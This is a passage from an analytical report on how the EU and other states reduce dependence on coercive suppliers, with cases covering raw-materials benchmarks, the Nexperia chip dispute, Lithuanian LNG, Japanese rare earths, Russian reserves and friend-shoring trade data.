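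Solar panels are a weaker case for de-risking, even though China has 63 per cent of the world market. Pisani-Ferry and colleagues point out that if China stopped selling panels, those already on European roofs would keep producing electricity. The short-term harm would fall mostly on installation companies. A long interruption would slow the move to renewable energy, but buying more expensive panels now would certainly slow it too.

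### The raw-materials benchmarks

The Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 is the Union's main law for reducing dependence on imported minerals. It names 17 strategic raw materials and sets four benchmarks for 2030. The first three concern the Union's annual consumption, and the European Court of Auditors estimated their starting levels from the average for 2016 to 2020.

| Benchmark for 2030 | Starting level |
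|---|---|
| Mine at least 10% of consumption in the Union | 8% |
| Process at least 40% in the Union | 24% |
| Recycle enough to cover at least 25% | 12% |
| Get no more than 65% of any material from one foreign country | Five materials above the limit |

None of the benchmarks is binding, and the auditors found no document explaining how the Commission chose them. The EU was already close to the mining target when the law set it. The five materials above the 65 per cent limit are boron from Türkiye, processed lithium from Chile, and processed magnesium, gallium and rare earths from China.

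The first three benchmarks also combine all the materials, and the law has no method for weighting them. If each material counts equally, as in the auditors' estimates, the Union could reach the 40 per cent processing target by processing all of its own aluminium, nickel, manganese and silicon, but no magnesium, gallium or rare earths. Targets for total production under Kranz's certificates have the same weakness.

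The Union has made poor progress so far. It lost about half of its primary aluminium capacity between 2019 and 2023, partly because electricity is expensive in Europe. It signed 14 partnerships with mineral-producing countries between 2021 and mid-2025, but these had not yet made supplies more secure by 2024. Between 2020 and 2024, imports from the partner countries fell for 13 of the materials examined, rose for 13 and stayed the same for one. The partnerships were too recent to have opened many new mines by 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of their eventual value.

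According to Agence Europe's *Commission defends its strategic raw materials procurement policy*, the Commission defended its policy by saying that the audit covered only clean-energy materials, which are one part of industry's needs. The Commission is right about the audit's scope, but 15 of the 17 strategic materials are relevant to clean energy, so the benchmarks would look much the same if the auditors had included the other two.

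### What is law and what has money

Investment screening is the third main instrument. Under the 2019 law, a member government that examines a foreign takeover informs the other governments and the Commission, which can comment or give an opinion. The examining government then decides whether to allow the purchase, forbid it or attach conditions. In December 2025 negotiators for the Council and the Parliament agreed on a stricter version that would require every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive sectors.

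| Measure | Legal position in late November 2026 | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Coercion Instrument | In force, never used | Needs little |
| Critical Raw Materials Act | In force, with non-binding benchmarks | No EU money of its own for strategic projects |
| Investment screening | 2019 law in force since 2020; negotiators agreed a revision in 2025 | Needs little |
| Chips Act of 2023 | In force | Mostly national subsidies |
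| Two suppliers in high-risk sectors | Idea from December 2025 | None set aside |
| "ReadyEU" trade tool | Commission proposal due on 9 December | Needs little |

The name "ReadyEU" is provisional. *EU reportedly nears new trade tool to restrict market access* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's Global Times, cites a Bloomberg report that the same package will include measures to diversify important supplies, such as tariffs, quotas and investment in other sources. The Commission also put forward a technology package in June 2026.

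The laws that are furthest along thus cost governments little. According to the auditors, the Union allocated about €1.8 billion to critical raw materials from 2014 to 2027, or some €130 million a year, and the Commission did not track what the money achieved. The European Investment Bank, the Union's public lender, now plans to finance raw-material projects with €2 billion a year, and Germany has set up a €1 billion fund. But member states allocated €540 billion to the energy crisis in less than a year and a half, about 300 times what the Union allocated to critical raw materials over fourteen years. Energy is a much larger part of the economy than minerals, so some gap is expected, but its size suggests that governments pay much more readily after a loss than before one.

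### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, which is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It makes many of its silicon wafers in Hamburg but had most of its chips packaged in southern China. On 30 September 2025, a day after the American Affiliates Rule extended export restrictions to companies like Nexperia, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take power over the firm's major decisions. The government said it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. Four days later, China's government stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant.

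Carmakers warned within weeks that they might have to halt production, and Honda cut output in North America. China began granting exemptions in November, after Trump and Xi agreed their truce, and the Dutch government then suspended its order. Euronews' *EU Commission sharpens its doctrine to counter foreign threats* (2025) described the blocked shipments as a test of Europe's economic resilience.

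The Union did badly on that test. The Chips Act had been in force for two years, but European governments had focused much of their attention and subsidy on more advanced chips. Investment screening could not help either, because Wingtech had bought Nexperia before the screening law applied. Many carmakers held only a few weeks' stock of the parts, and approving a new supplier for them usually takes months. In the shortage formula, both the stockpile and the head start were close to zero. Europe avoided a long shutdown mainly because the American and Chinese governments settled a wider dispute.

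The Dutch government had itself acted to prevent a future loss, and China retaliated within days. This fits the earlier argument that a precaution is riskier when it takes something from the rival, in this case control of a company. A larger stock of chips would have protected carmakers without giving China a reason to retaliate. The Commission added mainstream chips to its examples of high-risk dependencies two months later, again in reaction to events.

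### Why the Union hedges slowly

The Union controls trade policy, but member states control security decisions and most subsidies. According to Pisani-Ferry and colleagues, the Union's industrial laws mainly give governments more freedom to subsidise their own firms, which favours rich countries and large companies. Nobody is responsible for ensuring that the most dangerous dependencies shrink.

The member states also face different dangers. Wolf notes that jobs in high-tech manufacturing are concentrated in a few countries, so a shortage of Chinese components would do little immediate harm to the rest. The rest therefore have less reason to vote for countermeasures that might reduce their exports to China. Wolf suggests compensating whoever suffers most from foreign coercion. This could make agreement easier, but governments would first have to agree on who pays the compensation.

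Companies have their own reasons to delay diversifying. As in Kooi's model, they would pay for a hedge that mostly benefits others. A carmaker may also not know that two of its European suppliers depend on the same Chinese plant. The Commission has so far encouraged firms to diversify, but few will do so at a loss if their competitors keep buying the cheapest part.

Governments also fear retaliation, with some reason. Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026) reported China's threat over the proposed trade tool before the Commission had published a legal text. But taking a firmer line has not always made matters worse. The law firm Steptoe's *EU Momentum For Economic Security Tools Grows* (2026) reports that France and Germany signalled they were ready for a trade conflict shortly before talks in Beijing in October 2026. China then agreed to limit exports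 of hybrid cars and to make progress on rare-earth licences. Steptoe interprets these concessions partly as an attempt to weaken growing European unity, which would mean that China took the possibility of joint action seriously.

### The case for going slowly

Slow de-risking can also make economic sense. Pisani-Ferry and colleagues report simulations by Baqaee and others in which the G7 countries and the rest of the Union stop all trade with China, Russia and their partners. A sudden break would reduce German output by 3 to 5 per cent in the short term. With a gradual break, the loss would be about 1.25 per cent for Germany and 0.5 to 0.7 per cent for most other European countries, because firms would have time to find other partners.

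By these figures, gradual change would cost Germany less than a sudden break, but they don't show that it should decouple in advance. Suppose a sudden break would cost 4 per cent of output a year for three years, and 1.25 per cent a year after that. Decoupling beforehand would save 2.75 per cent in each of the three years, or 8.25 per cent of one year's output in total. But Germany would lose 1.25 per cent of output in every year between decoupling and the break. If the break came more than about six and a half years after Germany decoupled, decoupling early would have cost more than it saved, and if the break never came, the whole cost would be wasted.

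Selective de-risking avoids most of that cost by leaving the rest of the trade in place. Pisani-Ferry and colleagues would support a general reduction in trade with China only if a very costly break is sufficiently likely, firms are not diversifying enough on their own, and targeted measures are not reducing overall dependence. The simulations divide the economy into 56 sectors, so they may understate the danger from narrow chokepoints, which is another reason to focus de-risking on a few goods.

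This defence applies only if the Union makes steady progress on the goods it has selected. It has not done so for raw materials, and the lost time is hard to make up. A new mine in Europe usually takes 10 to 15 years to open, so one whose planning began when the Raw Materials Act passed would probably miss the 2030 benchmarks. In 2008, the Commission had already identified slow permits as an obstacle to new mines. The Act required every member state to open a single permit office by February 2025, but nine months later 16 of the 27 had done so.

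## Paired cases of states that hedged at different times

Some members of the European Union didn't wait for a common policy. Lithuania opened a terminal for liquefied natural gas in 2014, eight years before Germany opened its first, although both bought gas from Russia's Gazprom. Because the threat is similar in pairs like this, they help to show why one government hedges early and another late.

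### Russian gas in Lithuania, Poland and Germany

Gazprom, Russia's state gas exporter, cut deliveries to Ukraine for several days in January 2006 during a dispute over prices. In January 2009 another dispute stopped Russian gas from crossing Ukraine to the rest of Europe for about two weeks. Bulgaria and Slovakia had severe shortages, while Germany managed with stored gas and deliveries by other routes. In June 2014, three months after Russia annexed Crimea, Gazprom cut Ukraine off again.

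Lithuania produces no gas and depended entirely on Russian supplies until 2014, according to the International Energy Agency's *Lithuania Natural Gas Security Policy*. It paid $488 per 1,000 cubic metres when Russian gas averaged $385 across the EU, according to The Moscow Times' *Lithuania Curbs Russian Energy Dependence With Floating LNG Terminal*. In 2010, the government gave final approval for a terminal that could receive liquefied natural gas (LNG), which ships can bring from any exporter.

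Lithuania's terminal is the best-known example of early hedging in Europe, but the country had already suffered energy cut-offs. The Soviet government cut off Lithuania's oil and most of its gas for some weeks in 1990, after Lithuania declared independence. In 2006 Russia closed the oil pipeline to Lithuania's only refinery, citing a leak, shortly after the owners agreed to sell the refinery to a Polish company. The terminal was therefore a level 2 reaction, though it came well before the crisis of 2022.

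The terminal is a ship, the *Independence*, that stores LNG and turns it back into gas. Onshore construction cost €101 million and the ship's ten-year lease €521 million, according to The Baltic Course, a regional news site. Lithuania paid through state-guaranteed loans and a levy on all users of the gas network, as the European Commission's *State Aid SA.57032 (2020/N)* (2020) sets out. For 2015 the levy was about €29 on an expected gas price of €451 per 1,000 cubic metres, according to the regulator's figures in L24's *Gas price in Lithuania to increase by EUR 29*.

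The New York Times' *Lithuania Offers Example of How to Break Russia's Grip on Energy* (2014) reported that Gazprom cut its price by about 20 per cent in May 2014, months before the ship arrived. On a price of $488, the cut saved nearly $100 per 1,000 cubic metres, more than twice the levy. Under the break-even formula, the hedge would then have covered its cost through the concessions Gazprom could no longer extract, even if Russia had never cut off the gas.

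The terminal may not fully explain the lower gas price. The European Commission had been investigating Gazprom's pricing since 2012, and Lithuania was suing the company for about $1.6 billion. OSW, a Warsaw research centre, called the terminal Lithuania's "trump card" but thought the government might also offer to drop the lawsuit during the price talks. The terminal's operator later claimed that cheaper gas had saved consumers an average of €160 million a year, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Lithuania takes ownership of FSRU Independence* (2024). That estimate depends on what Gazprom would have charged without the terminal, which nobody can observe.

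Lithuania also committed to buying a minimum amount of LNG, even though LNG cost more to supply than Russian gas. Schulte and Weiser (2019), in *LNG import quotas in Lithuania*, use a model to show how this can benefit consumers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country buys 100 units of gas from a monopolist at 12 each, for a total of 1,200. If it buys 25 of those units as LNG at 13 instead, the monopolist has a smaller market left and may lower its price to 10 to keep it. The country then pays 325 for LNG and 750 for the monopolist's gas, for a total of 1,075.

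Lithuania kept buying Russian gas when it was cheaper. LNG made up only 35 per cent of its gas imports in 2018 and 62 per cent in 2021, according to the Lithuanian energy regulator, NERC (2024). Russia directly supplied about 26 per cent of the country's gas in 2021 (Graphic News, *Lithuania becomes first EU member to cut off Russian gas*, 2022). Some of the rest came from storage in Latvia, which usually held Russian gas too, so the total Russian share may have been as high as 38 per cent. But unused capacity at its LNG terminal let Lithuania replace that gas within weeks. At the start of April 2022 it stopped importing Russian gas for its own use and ordered three large LNG cargoes a month (Lithuanian Ministry of Energy, *Lithuania completely abandons Russian gas imports*, 2022).

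Poland moved more slowly. In 2006, when gas disputes between Russia and its neighbours had briefly reduced Polish supplies, the government decided to build an LNG terminal at Świnoujście. The first cargoes arrived in late 2015. In 2019 Poland told Gazprom that it would not renew its main contract after 2022, and it planned to open a pipeline from Norway just before the contract ended. Russia cut off Poland's gas in April 2022, five months before the pipeline was ready. Polish storage was about three quarters full, which was unusually high for April, and the country avoided rationing.

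| | Lithuania | Poland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian share of gas imports before hedging, or around 2010 | 100% | Nearly 90% | Around 40% |
| Russian share in 2021 | 26–38% | About 60% | About 55% |
| Main project before 2022 | Floating terminal | Terminal and Norwegian pipeline | Pipelines from Russia that avoid Ukraine |
| Approximate cost | €620 million over ten years | €1 billion, plus up to €2 billion shared with Denmark | Not a hedge against Russia |
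| Russian deliveries in 2022 | Lithuania ended them in April | Russia ended them in April | Russia reduced them from June and ended them by September |

German governments responded to the disputes of 2006 and 2009, but they saw Ukraine as the unreliable link and supported the Nord Stream pipelines, which bypass it. This view had some basis in Germany's experience, since Soviet and then Russian gas had arrived since 1973, through the worst years of the Cold War. Lithuania's experience suggested that the supplier itself was unreliable.

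When Russia reduced deliveries in 2022, Germany filled its storage at very high prices, burned more coal and imported gas through its neighbours' terminals. It opened its first LNG terminal that December, less than ten months after the government announced the plan. The government also set aside up to €200 billion to support households and firms, and nationalised Uniper, the largest importer of Russian gas. Germany never had to ration gas. It was able to hedge late partly because it was rich and partly because others had already built spare terminals and ships.

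An earlier hedge would probably have been worth the money for Germany. Russia was sending it roughly 50 billion cubic metres of gas a year, and the *Independence* can handle almost 4 billion, so replacing all the Russian gas would have taken about thirteen such ships. At Lithuanian prices, they would have cost around €8 billion over ten years. If they had reduced Germany's losses from a cut-off by €80 billion, they would have been worth leasing as long as the chance of a cut-off was above 10 per cent. But the ships would only have let Germany import gas, so it would also have needed long-term supply contracts to get most of that benefit.

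Lithuania's LNG terminal meant that the country could always get gas and that Russia could not threaten to withhold it, but it gave little protection from high prices. The European gas price rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to more than €300 at its peak in August 2022, and LNG sellers charged Lithuania accordingly. Achema, the fertiliser maker that normally uses over half of the country's gas, stopped production that September because gas was too expensive. Lithuanian consumer prices rose by about 19 per cent in 2022, compared with about 9 per cent in Germany, though German subsidies and other causes explain part of the gap.

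### Rare earths after 2010

In September 2010 Japan's coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had rammed two of its ships near disputed islands. Rare-earth shipments from China to Japan then stopped for nearly two months, according to *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*, by the French think tank Ifri. China supplied about 90 per cent of Japan's rare earths at the time.

China's government denied that it had imposed an embargo, and *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan* questions whether the widely repeated story is true. Shipments may instead have been delayed because China had cut its worldwide export quota for 2010 by 40 per cent, to just over 30,000 tonnes, and exporters had nearly used it up, as Ifri pointed out during the dispute. Japanese officials also played down the delays at first.

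The evidence for a deliberate stoppage is stronger. In a Japanese government survey, all 31 responding firms that traded in rare earths reported obstacles to exports, and most of the trouble began after 21 September. ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* also cites a manufacturing executive in China who said customs officials had told him to stop exports until the 29th. A nearly exhausted quota would not explain an order with an end date. It's less clear whether leaders in Beijing gave the order or customs officials acted on their own. This hardly mattered for Japan's decision to hedge, since Japanese firms could not get the metals either way.

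Japan's government set aside about ¥100 billion, or $1.2 billion, that autumn for recycling, substitutes and new sources. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to invest $250 million in Lynas, an Australian mining company that was building a refinery in Malaysia. China's share of Japan's rare earth supply fell to about 60 per cent by the late 2010s. It has since risen to around 70 per cent as demand has outgrown the new sources, according to an Institute of Energy Economics figure cited in *Lessons from Japan’s efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths*.

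The United States and the European Union relied mainly on legal action. With Japan, they challenged China's export quotas at the World Trade Organization in 2012 and won, and China abolished the quotas in 2015. That removed one restriction but did not create another supplier. The American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California with private money and went bankrupt in 2015, after prices collapsed. The price collapse also hurt Lynas, but its Japanese lenders gave it more time to repay and it survived.

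China's share of American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals fell from over 90 per cent before 2010 to about 70 per cent in the early 2020s, so American import dependence looks much like Japan's. But the United States still lacked a secure supply of refined metals, because Mountain Pass, under new owners, sent most of its ore concentrate to China for refining until 2025. The European Union has relied on China for nearly all its rare earths throughout.

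America and Europe were only partly bystanders, because China had held back shipments to them too, according to the Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy* (2010), which asked whether the return of trade would "lull the developed world back into dependence". If that account is correct, a brief loss of supply was not enough to make a government hedge. Japan differed in that it was the apparent target, had a continuing territorial dispute with China, and had large car and electronics industries that needed the metals.

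The shock was also milder than the headlines suggested. According to Gizmodo's *How China's Rare Earth Weapon Went From Boom to Bust*, smugglers took 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a year out of China, which is close to the whole legal quota for 2010. Exporters also got around the rules by mixing rare earths with small amounts of other metals. Governments that saw supplies continue and prices fall had some reason to think the market would solve the problem again.

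China's licensing rules of April 2025 tested the different responses, and Japan did not clearly do better than the United States or Europe. Suzuki stopped making its Swift car for more than a week in late May and early June, Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May, and several European parts makers shut production lines. There were too few stoppages to rank the three economies.

Fifteen years of hedging had not given Japan a second large supplier of the rare earths that China restricted in April 2025. Lynas mainly supplied lighter rare earths, such as neodymium, while the restrictions covered heavier ones, such as dysprosium, which helps magnets work at high temperatures. Lynas did not produce separated dysprosium until May 2025, in Malaysia. Some Japanese manufacturers had learned to use less dysprosium, which should have helped. Japanese money may also have kept Lynas in business,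 and in 2025 Lynas was the only large producer of separated rare earths outside China.

### Russia's payments and reserves

Russia prepared for financial sanctions much more thoroughly in one area than in another. In March 2014, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks because of American sanctions. The government then set up a national system that processed all domestic card payments, and the central bank began building SPFS, an alternative to SWIFT. These were level 2 reactions to a small loss, eight years before a much larger one.

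When Visa and Mastercard left Russia in March 2022, cards that Russian banks had already issued kept working inside the country. The hedge was weaker abroad, and some Turkish banks stopped accepting Mir, the Russian card brand, after an American warning that September.

In a summary of their work on economic power, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues report that the American-led coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from 94 to 84 per cent before the invasion. They estimate that this roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia and helped soften the sanctions' effect. Other causes may have mattered more. High energy prices brought Russia record export income, and Western governments left Gazprombank connected to SWIFT so Europe could pay for gas. Russia's central bank also doubled its interest rate to 20 per cent and restricted transfers abroad.

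The central bank's reserves were much more exposed. After new American sanctions on Russian companies, the bank had cut the dollar's share from over 40 per cent in early 2018 to about 11 per cent by January 2022. But about a third of the reserves was in euros, and some was in pounds and yen. Western governments froze around $300 billion of the more than $600 billion total. They could not reach the yuan or the gold held in Russia, which together made up nearly 40 per cent. Moving from dollars to euros had protected Russia only against the United States acting alone.

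The Russian government had seen the United States block much of Iran's reserves and, in 2021, freeze Afghanistan's. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said in March 2022 that nobody had expected the West to do the same to Russia. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the central bank's choices are consistent with his claim.

Both cases involve the same government and the same opponents, so differences in national wealth or political system cannot explain the contrast. Russia built a substitute where it had already suffered a loss and took fewer precautions where it had not. But replacing the reserves would also have been much harder than building a national card network. The network needed computers and a law requiring banks to use it. Reserves have to be easy to sell in a crisis, and swapping several hundred billion dollars' worth of euros, pounds and yen for gold or yuan would have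 made Russia's reserves harder to use. Moving that much money in the months before the invasion might also have revealed the plan, which few Russian officials seem to have known about.

### Kelanic's theory of oil and blackmail

The political scientist Rosemary Kelanic offers a theory of when states prepare in advance. In *Black Gold and Blackmail* (2020), she asks why great powers fear losing oil at all, since a world market lets them buy from someone else if one exporter refuses to sell. Her answer is blockade, because an enemy that controls the sea can stop every seller's oil at once. A great power's vulnerability then depends on two things:

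- **Petroleum deficit:** how far its own production falls short of what it needs for its strategic aims.
- **Disruptibility:** how easily an enemy's armed forces could stop its imports.

As a great power becomes more vulnerable, it accepts more expensive strategies. The cheapest is self-sufficiency, through stockpiles, drilling or synthetic fuel. Next comes indirect control, which means keeping oil-producing territory in friendly hands. Direct control, or conquest, is the most expensive and the riskiest, and only states with a large oil deficit and imports that are easily disrupted attempt it. By PRIO's count, Kelanic tests the theory on eleven full cases and two shorter ones from Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States.

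In a review in *Roundtable 13-4* (Karam, Ashford and colleagues, 2021), the historian Anand Toprani objects that a state can pursue several strategies at once. Kelanic replies there that her theory predicts the most a state will do, and that the state may also keep its cheaper measures. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a government that does less than predicted may still be moving towards that maximum.

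Some of her cases also began with a scare. British officials did not treat oil as strategic before the First World War, and they sought control of Mesopotamia's oil only after fearing a shortage in 1917 and 1918. Toprani thinks Britain and France exaggerated the shortage to build up their reserves, but the fear still came before the attempt to control Mesopotamia's oil. The United States is a better example of acting in advance. In 1959, fourteen years before the Arab embargo, it began limiting oil imports to protect domestic production. But American oil producers gained from the quotas, and the policy used up the country's own reserves faster.

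Kelanic's theory covers the risk that an enemy navy will cut off imports, but Lithuania and Germany, which both imported nearly all their gas, were in danger from the seller. Kelanic can discount sellers' threats because oil has a world market, while a country at the end of a pipeline can't easily change suppliers. Lithuania's terminal made its gas supply more like an oil supply. Germany's inaction fits the theory because its pipelines ran directly from Russia, so there was little risk of a blockade by Kelanic's measure of disruptibility. But the theory would have missed the risk that Russia itself would cut off the gas, as it did in 2022.

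Rare earths fit Kelanic's theory less well. American missiles and fighter aircraft need them, and the United States depended on its main military rival for refining, yet it made few large public investments before 2025. Kelanic expects governments to prepare for military threats but not for peacetime price rises, so the theory may still hold if officials saw the 2010 episode as a price problem. Russia's reserves are harder to explain this way, because its government left about half of them within its opponents' reach while planning an invasion.

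Kelanic's theory is about great powers and oil, and most of her cases date from before 1973. Outside that field, it identifies vulnerable states better than it predicts when they will hedge.

### What separated early and late hedgers

Almost every government in these cases committed money only after a threat or a loss of its own.

| Hedge | What had happened by then | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|
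| Poland's LNG terminal, 2006 | Cuts to Ukraine and Belarus that briefly affected Poland | 1 |
| Lithuania's LNG terminal, 2010 | Past cuts to its oil and gas | 2 |
| Japan's rare-earth programme, 2010 | The stoppage of that autumn | 2 |
| Russia's payment systems, 2014 | Card companies' withdrawal from several banks | 2 |
| Germany's LNG terminals, 2022 | Russia's threat to stop gas unless buyers paid in roubles | 2 |
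| Large American investments in rare earths, 2025 | China's licensing rules | 2 |

Poland came closest to hedging in advance, though its leaders had decades of other reasons to distrust Russia. Most of the early hedgers therefore suffered a small loss first and then prepared for a larger one. The late hedgers were less exposed to the same events or recovered from them quickly.

Direct experience and trust are hard to separate here, because governments judged suppliers largely by how the suppliers had treated them. Germany had been a favoured customer for decades, while Lithuania paid some of the highest prices in Europe. A supplier that wants to delay its customers' hedging therefore has a reason to treat the largest ones well and pressure only small ones.

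The cost of the substitute influenced how much each government did. One ship could meet all of Lithuania's needs, and Russia could afford a national card system. Refining heavy rare earths was slow and unprofitable, even for Japan, which had strong reasons to try. That may explain why Japan's early start brought it less security than Lithuania's.

Firms that profited from the dependence worked against hedging. German chemical and energy companies had invested in Russian gas fields and pipelines. Lithuania had similar opposition, and President Dalia Grybauskaitė accused companies and lawmakers with links to Gazprom of interfering with the terminal. The project went ahead anyway, so such interests can delay a hedge without preventing it. Lithuanian consumers also had a reason to want an alternative because Russian gas was expensive, a reason German consumers lacked until 2021.

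These explanations rest on a few cases that are famous because something went wrong. A fair sample would also include countries that relied on one supplier for decades and never regretted it. Before 2021, Germany might have seemed to be one of them, while Lithuania was paying a levy for a terminal that ran at only half its capacity in 2019, its busiest year until then.

A successful hedge can also prevent the coercion that would have shown its value. When China and Japan quarrelled over the same islands again in 2012, China did not stop rare-earth shipments. Japan's new suppliers may have made the threat less useful, but Lynas had barely begun production, and China may instead have seen that the first stoppage encouraged its customers to look for other suppliers.

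## What trade and investment data show about friend-shoring

Japan's 2011 investment in the Australian company Lynas was an early case of friend-shoring, or moving supply chains to allies. The term became common only in April 2022, when Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, used it in a speech seven weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to the Atlantic Council's transcript, she argued that countries with a strong position in key materials or technologies must not be able to "exercise unwanted geopolitical leverage", and proposed moving supply chains to "a large number of trusted countries". Trade data can show whether supply chains then moved, but it is harder to tell whether anyone moved them as a precaution.

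Yellen openly drew a lesson about China from Russia's behaviour. Shalal and Burns of Reuters report that she told another audience that Russia had shown the harm trade could do when used for coercion, and that America had to reduce similar vulnerabilities to countries like China. That reasoning belongs at level 1, or at level 2 if one counts the rare-earth shipments that China withheld from American buyers in 2010.

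### From a speech to an alliance

The American government used rewards and penalties to move supply chains. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 tied half of its tax credit for electric cars to battery minerals from the United States or countries with which it had free-trade agreements. The credit was meant to justify new mines, but Congress ended it in September 2025, only about three years after the act. The extra tariffs that President Trump introduced on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019 pushed importers away from China but did not direct them to allies. Yellen accepted that relying on trusted partners might raise costs for businesses and consumers, but said that taxing imports was not the answer, according to OODA Loop's *Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen calls for a reshaping of global supply chains* (2022).

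Pax Silica, an American-led alliance, extends friend-shoring to chips and the rest of the AI supply chain. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain joined the United States in signing its founding declaration in December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). China had already restricted rare earths twice that year, so the alliance was a level 2 reaction. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls for "reducing excessive dependencies" and covers everything from mineral refining and energy to frontier models, the most capable AI models. It does not name China, though Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) says the aim is to reduce dependence on China.

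The alliance grew quickly. It had 24 member countries by late June 2026, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The European Union also signed, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international cooperation as contributing to the EU's own "tech sovereignty".

On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. It defines the sensitive technologies and infrastructure that the signatories want to protect and proposes five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation. It sets no import targets, budgets or purchase requirements. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, did not sign.

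The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* reports that at least three members have committed funding, and finds that the American government gave more weight to what members can produce than earlier initiatives did. But most of Pax Silica is still an announced hedge, since signing a declaration does not itself shift purchases to friendly suppliers.

Pax Silica could also provide counter-leverage. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some commentators in India have called it a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. If the Chinese government believed this, it would have one more reason to pursue self-reliance.

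### Comparing trade within and between blocs

Economists look for friend-shoring with gravity models, which borrow their form from Newton's law. In the simplest one, trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies, Y₁ and Y₂, and falls with the distance D between them:

trade = G × Y₁ × Y₂ ÷ D

where G is a constant. Recent studies replace size and distance with a long list of constants: one for each pair of countries, one for each exporter in each year and one for each importer in each year. The pair constants absorb distance and a shared language. The yearly constants absorb anything that affects all of a country's trade, such as a recession or rising wages. The researchers can then ask whether pairs of countries in opposing blocs came to trade less than pairs in the same bloc.

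Many of these studies sort countries into blocs by their votes in the United Nations General Assembly. A statistical model places countries on a line so that those that usually vote together are close to one another. In *Recent Evolutions in the Global Trade System*, Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues (2025) use each country's position relative to the United States and China to form an American bloc, a Chinese bloc and a non-aligned group. They compare goods trade in 2022 and 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, with trade since 2001. A coefficient β in their model means a change of e^β − 1, so a coefficient of −0.133 is a fall of about 12 per cent.

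| Votes used to form the blocs | Coefficient | Trade between blocs, relative to trade within them |
|---|---|---|
| All votes, up to 2021 | −0.133 | −12% |
| All votes, up to 2023 | −0.315 | −27% |
| Economic votes only, 1971–2021 | −0.096 | −9% |
| All votes since 1990 | −0.136 | −13% |

The 27 per cent figure is the least reliable measure of how politics affected trade, because it uses votes that countries cast after the invasion. A government may have moved closer to one side because it expected to trade more with it. Airaudo and colleagues mention this possibility and make no causal claim. With votes from before the invasion, the fall is 9 to 13 per cent.

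Trade between the blocs could have grown despite the relative fall of 12 per cent. If trade within blocs grows from 100 to 120 while trade between them grows from 100 to 106, the model's estimate is a 12 per cent fall, since 106 is about 12 per cent less than 120.

*Changing Global Linkages* (Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of model and compares the period since the invasion with the early Cold War. It finds that trade between distant blocs fell by roughly 12 per cent relative to trade within them, and foreign direct investment (money that companies put into factories and subsidiaries abroad) by roughly 20 per cent. It describes the fragmentation as relatively small so far.

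During the Cold War, trade between the opposing blocs fell from around 10 to 15 per cent of world trade to less than 5 per cent, according to Gopinath's speech *Cold War II?* (IMF, 2023). World trade still grew faster than output, because countries within each bloc traded more with each other. After the Cold War, trade between rival blocs rose to almost a quarter of world trade, so a similar break would now cost much more. The measured shift towards friend-shoring is far from the complete fragmentation in the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model.

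Trade has shifted much more along the lines of military alliances. The French Treasury's *Geopolitical Fragmentation of Trade* estimates that since 2010 America's military allies have raised their imports from one another by around 40 per cent and cut their imports from Russia's military allies by 80 per cent, compared with trade involving countries outside both groups. It dates the start of this shift to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. But China has no formal military alliance with Russia, so these figures probably reveal little about dependence on China. Part of the fall also comes from Western sanctions on Russia, which are a form of economic coercion, and a gravity model cannot show whether a country cut its imports to hedge against coercion or to exert it.

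### Who replaced China in American imports

Product-level import shares are better for showing which suppliers replaced which. *Global Supply Chains* (2023), by the economists Laura Alfaro and Davin Chor, tracks where the United States buys each kind of product. China's share of American goods imports rose from about 6 per cent in 1994 to a peak of 21.6 per cent in 2017. It fell to 16.5 per cent in 2022, according to NBER's *Economics, Politics, and the Evolution of Global Supply Chains*. Between 2017 and 2022, Vietnam's share doubled to about 4 per cent, and Mexico's also grew.

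Alfaro and Chor found that where China's share of a product's imports fell by 5 percentage points, prices rose by almost 10 per cent for imports from Vietnam and about 3 per cent for those from Mexico. These figures are associations, and some of the increase may reflect better products. But they are what one would expect if many importers turned to the same few alternatives at once.

The first Trump administration added around 20 percentage points of tariffs on China, and the Biden administration largely kept them. *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade* (Alfaro and Chor, 2025), a follow-up to their earlier study, finds that the United States decoupled from China but not from the world as a whole. US importers mostly bought more from countries already among the top 20 suppliers, and Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan gained the most.

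Trade shifted faster after April 2025, when Trump announced new tariffs on nearly every country. By August 2025, China's share of American imports had fallen by more than 12 percentage points, according to NBER's *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains*. That would put the share a little under 10 per cent, about the same as when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

The gains and losses do not fit friend-shoring very well. Vietnam gained despite being a one-party communist state with no American alliance, while Canada and Japan, two of America's closest allies, each lost 1 to 2 percentage points. Taiwan is a friend, but its gain owes much to demand for AI servers. It is also the supplier most exposed to a Chinese blockade, so buying more from Taiwan may increase America's loss in the war that Kooi simulated.

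### Chinese parts in other countries' exports

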